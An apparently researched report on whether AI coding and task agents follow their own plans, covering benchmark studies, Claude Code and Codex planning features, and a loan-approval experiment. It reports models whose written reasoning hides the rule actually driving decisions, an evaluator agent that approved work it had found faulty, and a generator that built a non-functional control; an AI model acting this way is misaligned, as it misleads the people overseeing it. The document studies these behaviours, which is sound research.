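Leaving a plan in the context raised the success rate in six cases and lowered it in the other six, never by more than 4.4 percentage points. The plans could still have changed what the agents did along the way, so this is only weak evidence that they had no causal role. The results do suggest that training on outcomes would do little to make these models follow their plans more closely.

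Enforced plans did better than both alternatives in nine of the twelve cases. The paper's headline result, a rise from 48% to 92% for DeepSeek-V4 on ALFWorld, comes from using search plans on every task. Search tries more than three candidate plans per task on average and keeps the attempt that the judge model prefers. Extra attempts explain only part of the gain, because the same judge choosing among three runs without a plan reached only 53%. But search enforces the steps of a plan less than the other kinds of plan do. The program makes sure that the agent tries every candidate, but each candidate is a one-line sketch that the agent may depart from. Predefined plans come closest to a fixed list of enforced steps, and with them DeepSeek-V4 completed 56% of the ALFWorld tasks.

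Plan quality also did little to predict whether the agent would succeed. A judge model scored ALFWorld plans from 0 to 3, based only on the goal, the available tools and the plan. The correlation between score and success was never stronger than 0.181, so the score accounted for at most about 3% of the variation in success. One reason may be that the judge scored nearly every plan highly. Plans that DeepSeek-V4 wrote in the unenforced condition averaged 2.84, and scores bunched that close to the maximum can't separate good plans from bad ones very well.

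The kind of plan a model declared reflected the model more than the task. Gemma-4 declared a hierarchical plan for more than three-quarters of the Mind2Web tasks, and DeepSeek-V4 declared a sequential one for about four-fifths of the ALFWorld tasks. Oota and colleagues shuffled each model's choices among the tasks 5,000 times, and the real choices did not do statistically significantly better than the shuffled ones.

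### What enforcement guarantees

An unenforced plan predicts an agent's behavior only to the extent that the model tends to follow its own text, and further training can strengthen or weaken that tendency. When a program enforces a predefined plan, a reader who has the list of instructions knows their order whatever the model's habits are, even if the developer swaps in another model.

Once a reader knows the plan, no uncertainty remains about the order in which the program issues the steps. The plan therefore supplies all the information there is about that order, as measured by conditional mutual information, the formal counterpart to predictive value. The plan also has a causal role by construction, because editing the stored list changes what the program issues. With a sequential plan, both points apply only to the current step, since the agent may rewrite the rest.

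The guarantee covers the order of the instructions but not whether the agent finishes them. On ALFWorld, agents completed every step of 54% to 73% of predefined plans and 30% to 41% of hierarchical ones. On Mind2Web, they completed 3% to 9% of predefined plans and at most 2% of hierarchical ones. On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek-V4 finished an average of 1.4 of the 4.8 steps in its predefined plans, and it finished the whole plan in 1% of runs. It still fixed 37% of the bugs in those runs, so it left planned steps undone in nearly all of its successful repairs.

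The program determines which instruction the model reads next, but the model still chooses its actions within each step. For predefined plans on ALFWorld and SWE-bench Verified, the prompt calls the current step "a HINT, not a rigid script" and instructs the model to ignore it if the task needs something else. Hierarchical plans come with the same instruction.

Oota and colleagues didn't run their check on the enforced runs, because the program's records already show the order in which it issued the steps. The perfect order of enforced plans therefore can't be compared directly with the 12% to 68% pass rates of unenforced plans, since it describes the program's instructions and the pass rates describe actions. Running the same check on both would show how much closer enforcement brings the actions to the plan.

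A stricter program could close some of this gap by limiting the tools available in each step. An agent with no editing tool during a step meant for reading code can't patch anything then, however it interprets the instruction. Developers who remove enforced stages, as some makers of coding products have done, lose this guarantee and again depend on the model's tendency to follow its plan.

### Other agents that wrote their own plans

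*What Is Your Agent's GPA?* includes evidence from an agent with a different design, Hugging Face's Open Deep-Research, in which a manager agent plans the research and delegates searches to a second agent. Human annotators had marked 281 errors in 59 runs on GAIA, a benchmark of hard research questions. Of these, 65 involved a failure to follow the plan and only 14 a bad plan, though one error could count under several headings. Annotators rated 52 of the 65 failures to follow the plan as high-impact, compared with 3 of the 14 errors involving a bad plan. These error counts fit the finding that plan quality was a poor predictor of success on ALFWorld, but they don't show what share of steps or runs followed the plan.

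In that study, the judge model's scores for plan adherence had a correlation of 0.917 with a person's. This is much better agreement than the program had with people on ALFWorld, but the two results are hard to compare. The judge gave a score from 0 to 3, which allows for partial adherence, while the ALFWorld annotators had to choose between yes and no. The human scores also came from one annotator whose work a second person verified, so they don't show whether two people working independently would have agreed.

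The same study could measure adherence on only one of its three sets of runs. The other two, from a coding agent and a commercial data-analysis agent, contained no explicit plan, so the researchers left out the adherence judge for both.

Where there is no plan, an observer can still compare an agent's reasoning with the action that follows it. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) did this in *Say One Thing, Do Another?* for agents that operate phone apps from screenshots and write out their reasoning before each action. They used a separate model to infer, from the reasoning and the screen, which action the reasoning implied. They then compared the implied action and the actual one with a known correct action. In an execution gap, the reasoning implies the correct action but the agent does something else. In a reasoning gap, the agent acts correctly but its reasoning implies a different action.

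Execution gaps were more common than reasoning gaps in 14 of 18 combinations of model and benchmark. Some execution gaps may be errors of aim, since an action counts as correct only if all its details match. If an agent correctly decides to tap a button but taps beside it, the step counts as an execution gap, even though a reader could tell from the reasoning what the agent was trying to do. But the two gaps together understate the mismatch between reasoning and action, because they leave out steps where both were wrong and didn't match each other.

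Reasoning gaps bear more directly on agents trained end to end. AgentCPM-GUI, a model trained on Chinese phone apps, scored highest on a benchmark of such apps for both reasoning and actions, but still had a large reasoning gap. Dong and colleagues think its training encouraged shortcuts from the screen straight to the action, and they warn that stronger training may improve what an agent does while making its reasoning less faithful. The evidence is suggestive at best, since AgentCPM-GUI also inferred the actions implied by the reasoning, including its own.

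Dong and colleagues compared versions of UI-TARS, another model for operating apps, with 2, 7 and 72 billion parameters on a benchmark of Android tasks. Both kinds of gap shrank with each increase in size, but even the largest version had an execution gap in more than 10% of steps, although it had written its reasoning immediately before acting.

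## Claude Code: the to-do list, plan mode and the three-agent builder

A program that enforces a plan can hold the agent to steps that turn out to be wrong. Anthropic had this problem with Claude Code, the coding agent it released as a research preview in February 2025, and it loosened the scaffold's planning features as its models improved. Most of what outsiders know about these changes comes from Anthropic's own employees. They built the tools and read the logs, but they also had a product to promote, and they published almost no measurements of how well the agent's plans matched its actions.

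### From a fixed list to an editable one

At launch, Claude Code had a TodoWrite tool, which the model used to write a list of tasks at the start and check them off as it worked. The tool showed the list to the user, but the model still chose each action itself.

Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, described the history of its to-do list tool, TodoWrite, in Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* (April 2026). Even with the list, the model often forgot what it had to do, so the team had the scaffold insert a reminder every five turns. Later models treated these reminders as instructions to stick to the list, even when they had learned something that called for a change. The list also didn't suit groups of agents, and Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, had become much better at delegating work to subagents, which are further agents that it starts and instructs. Anthropic replaced TodoWrite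 with a Task tool, in which tasks can depend on one another, subagents can share updates, and the model can alter or delete tasks.

Reminders helped all four models in SWE-agent, but those reminders repeated a general bug-fixing routine that rarely goes out of date during a run. A to-do list can go out of date quickly if the model writes it before reading much of the code.

An invented example shows how the change affects a user who relies on the list to predict the agent's actions. A model lists six steps for adding a login page. At step three it finds that the codebase already has a password form, so steps four and five, which build one, are unnecessary. If it sticks to the list, it builds a second form, and the user's prediction is right about all six steps. If it edits the list, it replaces those two steps with one that connects the existing form, and the prediction is right about four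 steps, wrong about two, and missing one. The rigid list predicts better here only because the agent does useless work.

A user who rereads the list before each action can predict that action well in both cases, as long as the model edits the list before it acts. Researchers could easily check this by counting how often the next unchecked item describes what the agent does next, because every edit is a tool call that appears in the trajectory with the other actions. Anthropic's account includes no such count. It does suggest that the list influenced what the later models did, since reminding them of it kept them from changing course, but the team inferred this from watching the agents and didn't report an experiment.

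### A planner, a generator and an evaluator

Anthropic also built a larger scaffold on top of Claude to make whole applications without human help. In *Harness design for long-running application development*, Rajasekaran (2026) describes how he divided the work among three agents.

The planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a product specification. Rajasekaran told it to be ambitious about scope but to leave out detailed technical decisions, because a mistake in those would spread to everything built on them. In *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, Prabaker and Wilson (2026), who both work at Anthropic, describe this problem in an earlier scaffold. The scaffold's first agent could list hundreds of features, and later sessions had to carry out its mistaken design decisions.

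The generator writes the application. In the first version it worked in sprints, taking one feature from the specification at a time. The evaluator then clicked through the running application in a browser, as a user would, and graded the sprint on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any grade fell below a fixed threshold, the sprint failed and the generator received a list of faults.

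The specification was too general to test directly, so the generator and the evaluator first agreed on a sprint contract. The generator proposed what it would build and how to verify it, the evaluator criticized the proposal, and they exchanged drafts as files until both accepted one. A sprint contract lists what the finished feature must do and leaves the steps to the generator, unlike the plans in the ALFWorld experiments.

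Rajasekaran tested the scaffold with Opus 4.5 on a one-sentence request for a program that makes retro video games, and gave a single agent the same request. The single agent finished in 20 minutes for $9. Its program looked plausible, but the characters in the game didn't respond to the keyboard. The scaffold took 6 hours and cost $200. Its planner wrote a specification of 16 features spread over ten sprints, and the contract for the third sprint, which covered the level editor, had 27 criteria. The resulting game was playable, though a character sank into a platform, and one level was blocked by a wall too high to jump.

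The evaluator's bug reports refer to specific criteria in the contracts. The table paraphrases three of them from *Harness design for long-running application development*.

| What the contract required | What the evaluator found |
|---|---|
| Dragging the mouse fills a rectangle with the selected tile | The tool placed tiles only where the drag began and ended |
| The user can select and delete a character's starting point | The delete key needed two settings, and a click set only one of them |
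| Another program can reorder the frames of an animation | The server read the word "reorder" as a frame number and returned an error |

In each case the generator had written code for the required feature, but the code didn't work. The check that Oota and colleagues used, which only matches actions to planned steps, might well have passed all three. A contract that specifies results catches these failures, although it reveals little about which actions the generator will take or in what order.

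In early runs, the evaluator found real faults, then reasoned that they were minor and approved the work. Rajasekaran read its logs, looked for places where he disagreed, and rewrote its prompt over several rounds. Even then, it missed some bugs in features it hadn't tested thoroughly. He concludes from the logs that the evaluator kept the application in line with the specification, but he doesn't report how many criteria the generator met at the first attempt. The comparison with the single agent also can't isolate the effect of planning, since it rests on one run of each and the scaffold spent 22 times as much.

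### The second build, without sprints

The scaffold was slow and expensive, so Rajasekaran tried to simplify it. He first cut many parts at once, but the results got worse and he could not tell which parts had mattered. He then removed one part at a time. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 while he was doing this, and he took out the sprints. The generator now built the application in one long session, and the evaluator graded it at the end.

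Rajasekaran kept the planner. Without it, the generator wrote no specification before it started building, and the application had fewer features. This small test suggests that the specification affected how much the generator built. But the planner had also been told to be ambitious. A generator given that instruction directly might have built more without a planner, and he doesn't report trying that.

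For the second build, he asked for a music production program that runs in a browser. The table gives the time and cost of each phase.

| Phase | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | 4.7 min | $0.46 |
| First build | 2 hr 7 min | $71.08 |
| First evaluation | 8.8 min | $3.24 |
| Second build | 1 hr 2 min | $36.89 |
| Second evaluation | 6.8 min | $3.09 |
| Third build | 10.9 min | $5.88 |
| Third evaluation | 9.6 min | $4.06 |
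| Total | 3 hr 50 min | $124.70 |

The plan accounted for less than half a percent of the total cost. The two rounds of building after the evaluator's first report cost about $43, roughly a third of the total.

After the first build, the evaluator praised the design but reported that users couldn't move clips along the timeline, that the instruments had no control panels, and that the effects had no visual editors. The specification required all of these features. After the second build, the record button switched on and off without recording anything, and users still couldn't split a clip or resize it by dragging its edge.

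This result comes closer than any other in these accounts to measuring whether a newer model follows a plan that no program enforces step by step. Opus 4.6 worked coherently for over two hours, but it left out central parts of the specification and built at least one control with no function behind it. Someone who had read the specification and glanced at the screen would have overestimated what the program could do. Much of the match between plan and product came from the evaluator and the repairs it prompted. Because Rajasekaran changed the model, the scaffold and the task between the two builds, we can't tell from the results whether Opus 4.6 follows a specification better or worse than Opus 4.5.

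Without the sprints, a reader could no longer count on the generator to finish one feature and pass a test on it before starting the next. The specification still described what the application should contain, but the generator now chose the order of work.

According to Prabaker and Wilson, the scaffold regularly reinserts the original specification into the sessions of both the generator and the evaluator. These reminders remained in use, although reminders of a to-do list caused trouble in Claude Code. One likely reason is that the specification describes results and leaves the steps open, so what the model discovers along the way seldom contradicts it.

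### Each part of a scaffold is an assumption

Rajasekaran concludes from this work that, as a general rule, every part of a scaffold encodes an assumption about something the model can't do on its own, and that the assumption may be wrong from the start or become outdated when a better model arrives. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* likewise advises developers to test such assumptions as Claude becomes more capable. The planning parts of Anthropic's scaffolds, and the parts around them, fit the rule well.

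| Part | What it assumes the model can't do | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|
| To-do list with reminders | Keep track of the remaining work | Replaced it with tasks the model can edit |
| Context resets | Keep working steadily as its context fills | Dropped them |
| Sprints | Build for hours unless someone divides up the work | Removed them with Opus 4.6 |
| Planner | Set itself a large enough task | Kept it |
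| Evaluator | Judge its own work strictly | Kept it, but only at the end of a build |

A context reset closes the session and starts a fresh agent with notes from the old one. Anthropic used resets because some models hurried to finish as they neared their context limit. Its employees disagree about when the problem went away. Rajasekaran writes that Sonnet 4.5 had it and Opus 4.5 largely didn't, whereas Prabaker said in his talk that Opus 4.5 had it and that it disappeared with Opus 4.6. Such disagreements are a reason to treat the histories as recollections, which are more useful for the direction of change than for the details.

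Wilson describes a cycle in which developers find a weakness in a model, compensate for it in the scaffold, train the next model on the missing ability, and eventually delete the compensation. If planning goes through this cycle, learned behavior will replace the instructions that the scaffold used to give the model. A reader can inspect those instructions in the scaffold's code, but can only infer the learned behavior from what the agent does and any plans it still writes.

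### Plan mode and the forecast of its end

Unlike the parts in the table, plan mode involves the user. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, added it after he noticed users telling the model to plan something but not to write code yet. According to Anthropic's documentation from late 2026, the agent in plan mode reads files, runs commands to explore the codebase and writes a plan. It can't edit the source code until the user approves the plan, except in terminal sessions where the user has made it possible to bypass permission checks. The user can approve the plan and let the agent proceed on its own, approve it and review each edit, or send it back with comments. The user can also edit the plan in a text editor.

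Armin Ronacher, a programmer who doesn't use plan mode, inspected an earlier version of it from outside in *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?* (2025). He found that the plan was an ordinary text file in a folder belonging to Claude Code. The scaffold added a fairly short prompt that told the model to edit only this file and suggested four phases, from understanding the request to writing the final plan. The editing tools remained available, so the read-only rule was only an instruction to the model. The agent could also enter plan mode itself, and when it left, it read the file back and started working from it. The later documentation describes edits as blocked, so Anthropic may have tightened the rule since.

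Anthropic first tried attaching a list of questions for the user to the finished plan, but the answers could contradict the plan. It then built a separate tool that pauses the agent until the user answers, and prompted the model to use it especially during planning, so that the answers can shape the plan before the user is asked to approve it.

The forecast that plan mode would disappear comes from Y Combinator's *Inside Claude Code With Its Creator Boris Cherny* (2026), a video interview published on 17 February. A host asked whether models might soon need less explicit prompting, perhaps within six months, and Cherny answered "Maybe in a month." It is unclear who said the next line, that plan mode would no longer be needed in a month. An automatic transcript by Versolexis attributes it to Cherny in the interview itself but to the host Garry Tan, as a question, in the opening clip. Cherny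 then said that plan mode "probably has a limited lifespan", which his earlier answer and the rest of the conversation support.

Cherny was talking mainly about the user's switch for turning on plan mode. Claude Code had recently gained the ability to enter plan mode by itself, and his team wanted it to do so when a person would have chosen to. One host asked whether users would still need to work out what they wanted, even if they no longer feared the model would head in the wrong direction. Cherny answered by discussing how much supervision the model needed. But the host had identified another use of plans, which is to help users work out what they want. That use doesn't depend on any weakness in the model, since even a more capable agent can't know a preference the user hasn't formed yet.

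In March, Google added a read-only plan mode to its coding agent, Gemini CLI, which limits the agent to a subset of its tools while it plans (Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin, 2026, *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI*). In April, Anthropic released Ultraplan, which prepares the plan in the cloud and lets users comment on individual sections (The Decoder, *Claude Code's new Ultraplan feature moves task planning to the cloud*). Claude Code's documentation still included plan mode in late 2026, and Anthropic's changelog for 9 November lists a change to the tool that submits a plan for approval. In some cloud sessions, a user's custom script could previously replace the plan text after that tool had run, but the model now reads the original.

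In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that most paid plans would start in auto mode, in which an automated check reviews the agent's actions and blocks risky ones. Later versions extended this to every plan. The previous default was manual mode, in which the agent asked before most edits and commands. *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026), a developer's blog post from September, declares plan mode dead because of this change, but also lists it among the six modes that users can choose. Cherny's one-month forecast was therefore wrong if he meant that the feature would be removed, and is still open if he meant that users would eventually stop choosing it.

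### Does the work follow the approved plan?

Auto mode makes this question more important. In manual mode, a user who misjudged the plan could still catch a surprising edit when the agent asked permission for it. A user who approves a plan and switches to auto mode may see nothing more until the work is done. The automated check looks for actions that go beyond the user's request, target unfamiliar infrastructure or appear to stem from hostile text the agent has read. An edit that departs from the plan but stays within the request fits none of these categories. Anthropic reports that in its own tests auto mode caught more dangerous commands than manual review, but that result doesn't cover harmless edits that the plan ruled out.

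Cherny is confident that the work follows the plan. He said he started about 80% of his sessions in plan mode, and that once the plan was good, the recent Opus models stayed on track and did the right thing almost every time. Six months earlier, he had also needed to watch the agent after approving the plan. He also told The Pragmatic Engineer, a software development newsletter, that with a good plan Claude "will one-shot the implementation almost every time".

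These statements may not conflict with the low pass rates that Oota and colleagues found for unenforced plans, although they seem to. Cherny used stronger models and revised his plans with the agent before approving them. He was also judging whether the code came out right, which doesn't require the agent to follow every step. His condition that the plan be good is a problem, because a user may decide that a plan was bad only after the agent has failed to carry it out.

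A researcher could test the claim by changing one choice in a finished plan before approving it, such as which library the code should use, and checking which library the agent used. A Claude Code setting lets the user clear the planning conversation when approving a plan, so the researcher could run the test both with the conversation kept and with it cleared. If the agent followed the edited plan only when the conversation was cleared, that would suggest that it normally works from its earlier reasoning, and that the approved plan summarizes that reasoning but has little influence of its own.

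## Codex: no plan announced during the run, a plan file for long jobs

An approved plan may guide an agent's work, or it may only summarize the reasoning that does. OpenAI's advice on its coding agent, Codex, is relevant to both possibilities. In several guides, OpenAI tells developers not to have the model announce a plan during a run, because the model may then stop before the work is done. Yet for jobs that last hours, it recommends that the model write a detailed plan to a file and work from it. The model needs this file, unlike an announcement meant for the user, because it may have little else to work from once its context has filled up.

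### What OpenAI told developers, model by model

Codex CLI, the version of Codex that runs in a terminal, is an open-source scaffold around OpenAI's models. A derivative program on docs.rs, *agcodex-core 0.1.0*, preserves an early version of its prompt. In that prompt, OpenAI encouraged the model to record its steps with a tool called update_plan, which displays them to the user. The prompt also included examples of preambles, short messages about progress and next steps that a model sends while it works. One example states a plan for a single step: "Finished poking at the DB gateway. I will now chase down error handling."

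In September 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 trained further on software engineering. In its *GPT-5-Codex Prompting Guide* (2025), the company told developers to remove any request for preambles, because the model didn't support them and would probably stop early if asked for one. OpenAI also dropped the planning section from the prompt, because the model had learned in training to write good plans and to use the planning tool throughout a run. The new prompt had about 40% as many tokens as the GPT-5 prompt.

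OpenAI widened the advice in its later *Codex Prompting Guide*, which covers models up to GPT-5.3-Codex. The guide tells developers to remove all prompting for an upfront plan, preambles or other status updates, because such prompting can make the model stop abruptly. The recommended prompt still has rules for the planning tool, including one to put plans there and not message the user about them. OpenAI was therefore still encouraging the model to plan but discouraging it from announcing its plans.

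OpenAI brought the announcements back with GPT-5.3-Codex, which it tuned to open with a plan of one or two sentences and then report every one to three steps, including what it would do next. A passage in the same guide limits the advice against prompting for such messages to earlier models. But the guide still has the general instruction to remove those prompts, and OpenAI repeated it in *Using GPT-5.3-Codex*, so a developer who reads only the opening steps will get the older advice.

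The guidance for later general-purpose models is mostly about plans that developers write for the model. *Using GPT-5.5* advises developers to describe the outcome and let the model choose the path, unless the product requires a particular one. It says older prompts often spelled out the process because earlier models needed more help staying on track, and that this detail can now narrow the model's search for a solution. *Using GPT-5.6* reports that leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% in a sample of OpenAI's internal coding tests. The leaner prompts left out repeated instructions, examples and tool descriptions, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of removing a plan.

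OpenAI recommends short preambles for GPT-5.5, mainly so that users don't wait in front of a blank screen. For some coding agents it suggests a stricter instruction to announce the first step before writing any reasoning. That announcement can't summarize reasoning the model hasn't written yet. It may reflect a habit, or the model may base its reasoning on it. It would still help a user predict the first action if the model usually takes the step it announces, but OpenAI gives no figures on how often that happens.

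OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* reports that GPT-6 Astra asks the user more questions than earlier models did, and may stop where the user expected it to make a reasonable assumption and continue. It suggests telling the model not to stop at proposing a plan. *Using GPT-6.2*, from late 2026, goes further and recommends telling the model that if it is about to end its turn with a plan or a suggested next step, it should carry out the steps itself, provided it has authorization. Developers who adopt that instruction get more finished work, but their users lose a chance to read the plan before the agent acts on it.

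### Why a request for a plan might end the run

OpenAI reports that the Codex models stopped early but does not explain why. The explanation here is inferred mainly from how the scaffold decides that a run is over, which OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin describes in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026).

Codex CLI keeps calling the model until the model replies with a message and no tool calls. The program then shows the message and ends the turn, returning control to the user. A message without tool calls therefore normally means that the work is complete.

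If a developer's prompt tells the model to present its plan before fixing a bug, the model may write a four-step plan as a message without making a tool call. The program can't distinguish this message from a final answer, so it ends the turn before the bug is fixed.

Training could make this more likely. A model that has practiced on thousands of long tasks, making tool calls and writing to the user only at the end, will have learned to associate messages with finishing. Asking it for a message at the start then prompts it to stop, even though the same training taught it to persist until the task is done.

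OpenAI's fix supports this explanation. GPT-5.3-Codex labels each message as commentary or a final answer in a field called `phase`. OpenAI added the field to prevent early stopping when a prompt calls for preambles. Developers must send the labels back with the conversation history, and OpenAI warns that performance can drop significantly if they don't. The labels would help little if the model had stopped only to get the user's approval.

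Approval seems a better explanation for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI designed to consult the user more. People who ask for a plan often want to review it, and stopping is then correct. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI advises that when a user asks only for a plan, the model should report one and change nothing.

### The list in the planning tool

The planning tool avoids the problem because calling it doesn't end the run. The model submits a list of steps and marks each as pending, in progress or completed, with at most one in progress.

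In a comment in *plan_tool.rs*, on docs.rs, from another program derived from Codex, a programmer explains that the plan tool's function "doesn't do anything useful" except give the model a structured way to record a plan that other software can display. No code compares the plan with what the model does next. The plan can influence the model only because the tool call stays in the conversation, as a written thought does in ReAct.

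In its recommended prompt, OpenAI tells the model not to commit to tests or large refactors unless it will do them now. The model must also mark every stated intention as done, blocked or cancelled before finishing. The first rule could make the plan a better forecast of the model's work. The second makes the final version of the plan match the work regardless of what the original contained, so anyone measuring adherence should use the first version and count the cancelled items.

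Codex may be moving away from its update_plan tool. According to Daniel Vaughan's *The update_plan Tool Goes Opt-In* (2026), a post on a blog about Codex, a change merged on 31 August turned the tool off by default. Vaughan sees it as a liability for some teams that already track plans in another system.

### The execution plan

OpenAI still recommends planning before hard tasks. Its *Best practices* for Codex lists skipping the plan on complex, multi-step work as a common mistake. It suggests Plan mode, which resembles Claude Code's, for most users and a planning template for longer jobs.

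The template is PLANS.md, a file OpenAI published in *Using PLANS.md for multi-hour problem solving*. It contains the rules for writing an execution plan, or ExecPlan, a separate document for each large feature or refactor. The developer adds a line to AGENTS.md, the standing instructions that Codex loads automatically, telling the agent when to write one. OpenAI reports that a very similar file let Codex work for more than seven hours from a single prompt. OpenAI also says it did not train Codex on the term ExecPlan, so the agent has to follow the format from the instructions alone.

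The table lists the main parts of an execution plan.

| Part | What the agent must write there |
|---|---|
| Purpose | What a user will be able to do after the change, and how to see it working |
| Context | The relevant state of the code, with full file paths, for a reader who knows nothing about it |
| Plan of work and concrete steps | The sequence of edits, the exact commands and the expected output |
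| Validation | Behavior that a person can check, such as a web address that returns "OK" |
| Recovery | How to retry or undo a risky step |
| Progress | A checklist with timestamps that shows what is done and what remains |
| Surprises and discoveries | Unexpected bugs or behavior, with evidence |
| Decision log | Every decision, with its reason, date and author |
| Outcomes | What the work achieved, what is left and what the agent learned |

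The user can read the plan and check the approach before the agent starts. But OpenAI tells the agent to write for a complete beginner who has only the current code and the plan file. That beginner may be a person or a new copy of the agent with no memory of the earlier work, so the plan must define its technical terms and repeat any assumption it relies on. It should always be possible to restart the job from the plan alone.

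The agent revises the file as it works. At every stopping point it updates the checklist, splitting any half-finished task into what is done and what remains. If it changes course, it records why in the decision log, updates the rest of the file to match, and adds a note at the bottom. It goes on to the next milestone without asking the user what to do.

OpenAI wants this prompting to make the model implement the plan exactly, but also requires it to keep rewriting the plan, so the finished version can't show how well the first draft predicted the work. The agent is also instructed to commit its work often, so a researcher could recover any earlier versions it committed and check each against the actions that followed. OpenAI has not published such a comparison.

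Another OpenAI example, *Run long horizon tasks with Codex*, keeps the fixed and changeable parts of the plan in separate files. One file freezes the goals, constraints and tests of completion, so that the agent doesn't build something impressive but wrong. Another lists the milestones and the checks for each. This second file can change, so a reader needs the current copy to know what comes next.

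### Plans as memory

A context window is the maximum amount of text a model can use in one call, and a run with hundreds of tool calls can fill it. Codex then compacts the conversation by replacing the history with a shorter version. Bolin explains that early versions used a written summary. Codex now uses a list that includes an encrypted item, which carries over the model's understanding of the conversation but can't be read by users.

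Suppose an agent is moving a company's invoices to a new database. It discovers that the database strips the leading zeros from invoice numbers, so it decides to store them as text. Before it writes that code, the scaffold starts a new context window with no compacted history. The agent can still follow its decision if the decision log records it, but otherwise it will probably store the invoice numbers as numbers and lose the zeros again.

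By contrast, a message at the start telling the user that the agent will inspect the old tables and then copy them may well be accurate, but it has little or no causal role. If the message were deleted during the first window, the agent would still have the request, the files and its own reasoning, and would probably do the same work.

The difference follows from what the model can read. Let *H* be the history of the first window, *A* the agent's next action in the second, *U* the user's request and standing instructions, *C* the state of the code and machine, and *P* the plan file. If the second window starts with only *U*, *C* and *P*, then

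*I*(*H*; *A* | *U*, *C*, *P*) = 0

Someone who knows those three inputs gains nothing by also knowing the history. Anything the agent learned in the first window that isn't visible in the code must reach the second window through the plan. The plan therefore has a causal role if the agent reads and uses it. A human reader is also well placed to predict the agent's next actions, since the file holds the same notes the agent will work from.

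Compaction weakens the argument because its encrypted item also carries information from the old context window to the new one. So does reasoning that persists between turns, which has been the default since GPT-5.6. OpenAI warns in its GPT-6.2 guide that a model that loses its earlier reasoning can give worse answers and may use more tokens repeating work. The hidden material therefore seems to contain information that the visible conversation doesn't. A plan file may be the agent's main memory, or a copy that the agent rarely needs.

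The test suggested for Claude Code's approved plans would work here too. An experimenter would change one decision, such as how to store the invoice numbers, in the plan file between context windows and see whether the agent follows the edit only after a clean restart. Vaughan reports in *Agent Plans and the Task Artifact Gap* that Codex CLI can now save an approved plan to a file and clear the context before the agent starts on it, which would provide the clean restart.

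In theory, training on jobs that span several context windows should also favor accurate plans. If a plan falsely marks a task as done, the agent skips the task in the next window and the job fails, so outcome-based reinforcement learning makes such plans less common. But it doesn't favor notes that would help a human supervisor and not the agent. OpenAI doesn't disclose whether it trains Codex on jobs of this kind.

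### Plan files in public repositories

Few developers seem to keep such files where outsiders can study them. For *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026), Abubakar, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues scanned 36,710 GitHub repositories in May 2026 for plans in the folders that belong to Cursor, Claude Code and Gemini. They found 85 plan files in 10 repositories. One Salesforce repository held 66 of them, and a single developer contributed 64 of those. The scan didn't cover PLANS.md or other locations, and it missed plans that stayed on developers' own machines, so it can't show how common planning is.

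The 85 files averaged 178 lines. Of these, 54 had a section on implementation steps, 46 named files or locations, and 40 described tests or other checks. All three are also central parts of OpenAI's execution plan. But 78 of the files appeared in only one commit, and Abubakar and colleagues conclude that most were short-lived records of a task. Few developers or agents were maintaining them in the repository as OpenAI's rules require, though an agent could have revised a plan many times before anyone committed it.

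Abubakar and colleagues did not test whether the agents followed the plans or whether the plans improved the work. They propose comparing changes made with and without a plan by how quickly maintainers merged them and how often maintainers later reverted them. Where a plan names the files to edit and the repository records the resulting change, researchers could also compare the planned files with the files changed. This would measure adherence on real projects, provided someone committed the plan before the work began.

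## The loan-approval experiment: text that training leaves without a function

A plan file can matter to an agent because a later context window may hold little else. By contrast, a model that decides a loan from one word of the application can read the word and answer at once, whatever it writes in between. In *Do models say what they learn?*, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on such decisions, and it learned to follow the rule almost perfectly without ever stating it. In *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, Caleb Biddulph (2025) took this result as evidence that reinforcement learning leaves behind reasoning the model doesn't use. Further tests of the same model only partly support him. It could often answer correctly without reasoning, but when it had written some, its answer usually followed the text.

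### A rule that the reasoning never states

Arditi and colleagues used Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model with 7 billion parameters. They generated applicants with a random age, gender, education, occupation, nationality, income and expenses, all asking for $5,000. In the main experiment, the correct answer was to approve every Canadian and reject every American. They prompted the model to act as a loan officer and judge whether the applicant would repay, without mentioning the rule.

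The model wrote its reasoning and then a recommendation. A correct recommendation earned up to 2 points, and the right format and a valid answer earned up to half a point each. No reward depended on the content of the reasoning.

The model learned the rule within about 150 training steps and followed it on 99.5% of 2,000 new applications. It never gave nationality as a reason. The words "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 43.9% of its responses, mostly in a recap of the application, compared with 42.8% before training.

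In one pair of applications, a 65-year-old administrator earned $63,265 and spent $64,355. When he was Canadian, the model called the deficit a minor concern and approved the loan. When he was American, it wrote that the same deficit could indicate financial strain, and it rejected him.

Rules based on other attributes gave similar results. The model learned all of them except a rule to approve only people whose highest qualification was a high school degree. A second model judged whether the reasoning in each response used the relevant attribute to justify the decision, and the share that did changed only modestly during training. Net income was the one attribute the model often cited, but the citations could be misleading. When the rule was to approve people who spent more than they earned, the model wrote that small surpluses were dangerously thin and small deficits were negligible. The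 judge read one response at a time, so it counted both as honest uses of net income.

Arditi and colleagues call the work preliminary. They tested one model, and its earlier training as a polite assistant may have made it less likely to cite nationality or gender. They also chose rules that require no multi-step reasoning, and they expect complex strategies to need explicit reasoning.

### Did the recommendation depend on the text?

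To test whether the model used its written reasoning, Arditi and colleagues took 1,200 responses whose reasoning didn't mention nationality. They kept the reasoning, switched the nationality in the application and had the model recommend again. If the model had ignored its reasoning and relied only on nationality, every recommendation would have flipped, but about 85% stayed the same.

Biddulph predicted that the model would also do well without reasoning, and Arditi tested this by forcing it to answer immediately. The table combines these tests with two follow-ups from the comments.

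| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Nationality switched, reasoning kept | About 85% of recommendations unchanged |
| Nationality switched, reasoning kept, model free to add to it | 75% unchanged |
| Nationality switched, only the first half of the reasoning kept | About 37% unchanged |
| No reasoning, original prompt | 73.6% of recommendations follow the rule |
| No reasoning, prompt that asks only for a recommendation | 81.3% follow the rule |

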